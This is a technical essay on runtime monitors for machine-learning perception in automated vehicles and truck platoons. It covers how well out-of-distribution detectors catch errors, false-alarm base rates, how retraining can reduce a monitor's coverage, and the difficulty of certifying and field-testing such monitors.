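A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would correctly raise an alarm for the overturned truck and none for the ordinary trailer. But it would also raise a false alarm for the oddly coloured trailer and no alarm when the network missed the motorcycle.

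In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many network errors would be missed by a perfect detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no others. They could simulate this detector because they knew which of their test images were unfamiliar. They tested two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed kinds of object that the networks had never learned, and others contained familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or manipulated to fool the network. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests, because the networks also misread some familiar images. With altered images, it missed more errors, and many of its alarms were false. For example, one network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly and 80.4% after moderate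 brightening, so about four in five alarms on the brightened images would be false.

The 7% depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, and the mix on a road is probably much worse for this kind of monitor. Suppose a network misreads 6.3% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of the errors. With one unfamiliar image for every 100 familiar ones, it catches 14%.

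Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting unfamiliar images were not always the best at detecting errors. They therefore recommend scoring monitors on errors, which is easy to do with labelled test images. Setting up the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong also helps. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were correct.

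An error that a monitor catches may be harmless. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, with a stopped car ahead, the tracking software retains the car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames a second, a miss is therefore dangerous only as part of a run lasting 1.4 seconds. In a platoon, a run of four or five frames could be enough to cause a crash, because a follower at 10 metres has 0.45 seconds to respond if the leader brakes hard. So a monitor's score from ordinary driving may be a poor measure of how well it catches the errors that matter at short gaps.

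In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) give an example in which most errors were not dangerous. They studied an NVIDIA driving model that writes down its planned manoeuvre and then outputs a path. People compared the two in 100 cases where the stated manoeuvre was sound. The path didn't match the manoeuvre in 26 cases, and seven of those paths were unsafe. Two of the 74 matching paths were also unsafe. A perfect mismatch detector would therefore catch seven of the nine unsafe paths, but 19 of its 26 alarms would be for safe paths.

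### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that cover all of this. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor:

$SG = S_{monitored} - S_{alone}$

$RH = S_{perfect} - S_{monitored}$

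$AC = M_{alone} - M_{monitored}$

$S$ is an average safety score, and $M$ is an average score for progress with the journey. The subscripts stand for the network with its monitor, the network alone, and a network that makes no errors. In the simplest version, every wrong output counts as equally dangerous. Out of all images, safety gain is then the share where the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share where it misses one, and availability cost is the share it wrongly rejects.

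The simplest version can be very misleading. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in CARLA, in a scene where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the image's contrast and looked for objects that appeared from nowhere, and any alarm stopped the car. The researchers ran 53 drives with faults such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

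| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By image: was the detector wrong? | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| By drive: was there a collision? | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when scored by image, with modest losses from false alarms. When scored by drive, it prevented only half of the accidents, about four of eight. The 80% figure overstates how much driving is lost to alarms, because the first alarm permanently ended the drive, while the score by image understates the loss by counting a false alarm as a single lost frame. A follower that opens its gap after a false alarm loses many seconds of close following, but not the rest of the trip.

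In April 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applied the same measures to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The paper combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position and attitude, the general appearance of the image, and the network's internal features. Together they caught errors on 9.7% of the images, missed errors on 10.5%, and wrongly rejected 31.1%.

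Together, the monitors caught half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught almost as many errors, on 8.2% of the images. The monitor of internal features, used alone, did better relative to random rejection. It caught errors on 4.0% of the images and wrongly rejected another 6.6%, while random rejection at the same rate would have caught errors on 2.1%.

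Results on degraded images varied widely. In the heaviest fog, the appearance monitor rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the network's errors. The study concludes that the availability of such systems is still too low for safety-critical use. Platoons using this monitor would hardly ever form in heavy fog, which might be acceptable, but the monitor would provide little protection against errors caused by a frosted lens.

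The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* adds that an evaluation should check whether the monitor is fast enough and fits the vehicle's hardware. It also cites research in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that tests on stored images had missed. That is a good reason to score a platoon monitor by collisions and time spent at the short gap.

### One true alarm in a thousand

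Even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms if dangerous errors are rare. Suppose a follower's network processes 10 frames a second and makes a dangerous error once in a million frames, or about once in 28 hours. The monitor detects 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other frames. The probability that an alarm is right is

$P = \dfrac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$

where $p$ is the rate of dangerous errors, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Here $P$ is about 0.00095. The follower gets 36 false alarms an hour and one true alarm in about 29 hours, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is right.

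The monitor raises one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. If false alarms come at random and each widens the gap for a minute, the follower spends only about 55% of its time at the short gap. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million frames.

As perception improves, a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate raises more false alarms for each real error. Oboril and colleagues' motorway model allowed at most one serious miss in 20,000 hours, which is 720 million frames at 10 frames per second. If a network just met this limit, a monitor that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand would raise about 720,000 false alarms for each serious miss.

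A false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame is also optimistic by current standards. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) reports results at a 5% false alarm rate for a monitor that predicts collisions in simulated driving. At 10 frames a second, that would be 1,800 false alarms an hour. With a stricter threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more collisions.

Making the follower wait for three alarms in a row reduces false reactions, but by much less than it would if false alarms were independent. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever caused one false alarm is likely to cause another. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. Suppose instead that each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next frame. The 36 false alarms an hour then form about 18 runs, a quarter of which last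 at least three frames, so the follower still reacts to a false alarm four or five times an hour.

The best argument for waiting several frames is that real failures also persist. *TRIM* notes that failures often develop gradually, as an object becomes more hidden or a sensor degrades, and found that tracking a network's activity across frames detects missed objects better than judging each frame separately. A three-frame rule would miss few of these gradual failures.

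The rule adds a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 80 km/h travels 4.4 metres. That delay is acceptable when the warning comes early, as in Cheng and colleagues' simulations, where the median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before the collision. It is much less acceptable when the gap between vehicles is 10 metres.

### When the false alarm is the hazard

So far a false alarm has only wasted time and fuel. If it makes a follower brake hard, it can also cause a crash, as a phantom vehicle can, because the truck behind has no more room to stop than the follower does. A radio warning helps that truck, but a car close behind the last truck won't receive one.

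In the example there were about 1,050 false alarms for every true one. Even if every true alarm prevented a crash, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented if more than one in 1,050 false alarms led to a crash. The simplest form of the safety measures leaves out this harm because it counts false alarms only as lost availability, but the more general form from Guerin and colleagues can include it. They also tested a monitor that rejects emergency landing sites for a drone. When it rejected a good site, the drone sometimes had to land somewhere worse, so the safety gain was negative for some images.

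According to the survey, most systems respond to an alarm either by handing control to a person, which is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, or by braking hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. Even a correct alarm does not guarantee a good outcome. In the simulations of *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the remaining failures came after the monitor had activated the fallback, so better detection alone would not have prevented them.

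It makes sense for the follower to match its response to the strength of the evidence. If SafeML raises an alarm about an unusual image, the follower could ease off the accelerator and warn the truck behind. Those responses would rarely cause a crash, even at 36 alarms an hour. The follower could reserve hard braking for stronger evidence, such as a radar echo from something in the gap. This approach works for gradual problems like a dirty lens. If a car cuts in and brakes, easing off is too weak a response, so the follower still needs a second sensor that detects the car quickly and rarely raises false alarms.

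### How better training can weaken a monitor

Developers would like to test the network and its monitor separately. If the network alone would crash $r$ times per kilometre and the monitor prevents a share $c$ of those crashes, known as its coverage, the vehicle crashes at the rate

$r(1-c)$

Measuring each factor takes far less testing than measuring the final crash rate. After retraining the network, the developer would measure only $r$ again and reuse the old value of $c$.

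In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed that a monitor can fail to catch the errors that matter. They trained one neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor contained no machine learning. It used a lidar, which the driving network did not have, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and it braked if a collision was near. They ran all five versions of the network through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

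Each network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The same drives were then replayed with the monitor allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and changed the situation that led to the crash. The table shows the results with twice the normal number of vehicles.

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
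|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell by 26%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. In normal traffic, coverage fell from 76% to 57%, and the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.120 to 0.125 per kilometre.

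The stage 5 car crashed 0.174 times per kilometre, averaged over all four levels of traffic. A developer who had reused the coverage from stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The monitor still helped at every stage, and the stage 5 car was safer than the stage 1 car. The simulated car was far worse than anything a company would put on a road, since even the best version crashed about once in 8 kilometres with its monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, but make no claim about how common it is, which one training run can't show. Their design also prevented false alarms from causing crashes, so it left out another way retraining could make a vehicle less safe. A network might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that prompt the monitor to brake, and the unnecessary braking could cause a crash.

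The same thing could easily happen in a platoon. Suppose a developer retrains a follower's network on recordings of cut-ins, and it learns to detect nearly all cars in clear weather. The cut-ins it still misses will mostly be those in heavy spray, where a lidar monitor also performs badly. Retraining also causes a problem for monitors that use the network's internal features, because it changes those features.

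Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the network and monitor together whenever they change the network. Doing this on the road would be very slow. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of dangerous errors, it must catch 59 in a row. If a dangerous error occurs once every 28 hours, encountering 59 would take about 1,600 hours of driving. If one occurs every 20,000 hours, it would take nearly 1.2 million hours, or more than three years for 100 trucks that each drive ten hours a day. Retraining the network would restart the count, so most of this evidence will have to come from simulation.

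### Who certifies the monitor

If a vehicle's safety depends on a monitor, the monitor's integrity level must match the hazard. Reich and colleagues put that level at D, the highest, for a follower that might hit the truck ahead. Statistical monitors have trouble reaching it for much the same reasons as the networks they check. Their behaviour comes from training data and a threshold, and nobody can fully specify an unfamiliar image.

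Kläs and colleagues point out that a developer can measure a monitor's false alarm rate on ordinary data. The detection rate is harder to measure because developers lack a representative sample of out-of-scope inputs. It is easier to estimate for simple checks. In their German stop-sign example, they suppose that half of all out-of-scope cases occur because the vehicle has left Germany, and that GPS detects this 99% of the time. The check then catches at least 49.5% of out-of-scope cases. The 50% figure is an estimate, but an assessor can examine it.

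Giving the monitor a simpler job than the network's, such as detecting whether something solid is in the gap between vehicles, is more promising than adding a second monitor to check the first, because the second would need checking too. Engineers can write the simpler job as rules, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that rule-based monitors can be verified and certified.

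It also helps if the monitor and the network it checks use separate evidence. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a level D requirement between two components that each meet a lower level, provided the two are sufficiently independent. A radar and a camera network might qualify, but two camera networks with similar training data probably would not.

Terrosi and colleagues' monitor was simple and had its own sensor, but its coverage still fell to 57%. Verification can show that a monitor brakes for every obstacle it was designed to detect, but not what share of the network's failures involve such obstacles, because that share depends on the network.

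Some researchers instead train monitors directly on the errors that matter. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one trained on cases where a detector missed a person. It also uses a large pretrained model, so it can catch some misses even when the detector's internal features look normal. But this kind of monitor is itself a learned component, and certifying it is no easier than certifying the detector.

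To certify a perception component and its monitor, somebody has to establish how perception errors affect the safety of the whole vehicle. The survey describes this more basic problem as unsolved. For a platoon, solving it would mean knowing how often each kind of error causes a collision at each following distance.

### Learning from the road

A developer could start with a cautious safety case, then use data from operation to correct its figures and improve the network. But data from the road does not include the correct answers needed to measure accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that operators therefore often use changes in the input data as a stand-in for accuracy. This again confuses unfamiliar inputs with wrong outputs.

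The alternative is to record the sensor data and label it later. The survey describes storing the images that a monitor flags and retraining on them, which should reduce errors in the long run. But a developer who stores only flagged images will never find the errors that the monitor missed. Random samples avoid this bias, but if one frame in a million contains a dangerous error, people would have to label about a million frames to find one.

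Platoons offer some better triggers for recording. A follower could save the last 30 seconds whenever it brakes hard, a safety driver intervenes, or its measured gap disagrees with the leader's. If the network first detects a motorcycle already between the trucks, the software can also search earlier images for the moment the motorcycle became visible and count the frames in which the network missed it. None of these triggers would reveal a motorcycle that the network never detected and that left the gap without incident, so the estimated error rates would still be too low.

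There is little evidence from actual roads. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) connects two monitors to a system that records unfamiliar scenes and disagreements between perception networks for use in further development. Its evaluation so far is qualitative and covers each monitor separately, and tests on public roads are still to come. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that several operators of automated vehicles have reported missed detections. These reports don't relate the number of misses to the distance driven, so an error rate cannot be calculated from them. A useful record for a platoon would give the hours driven at each gap between vehicles, the number of alarms, how many alarms were correct, and how many dangerous errors were discovered that had not triggered an alarm.
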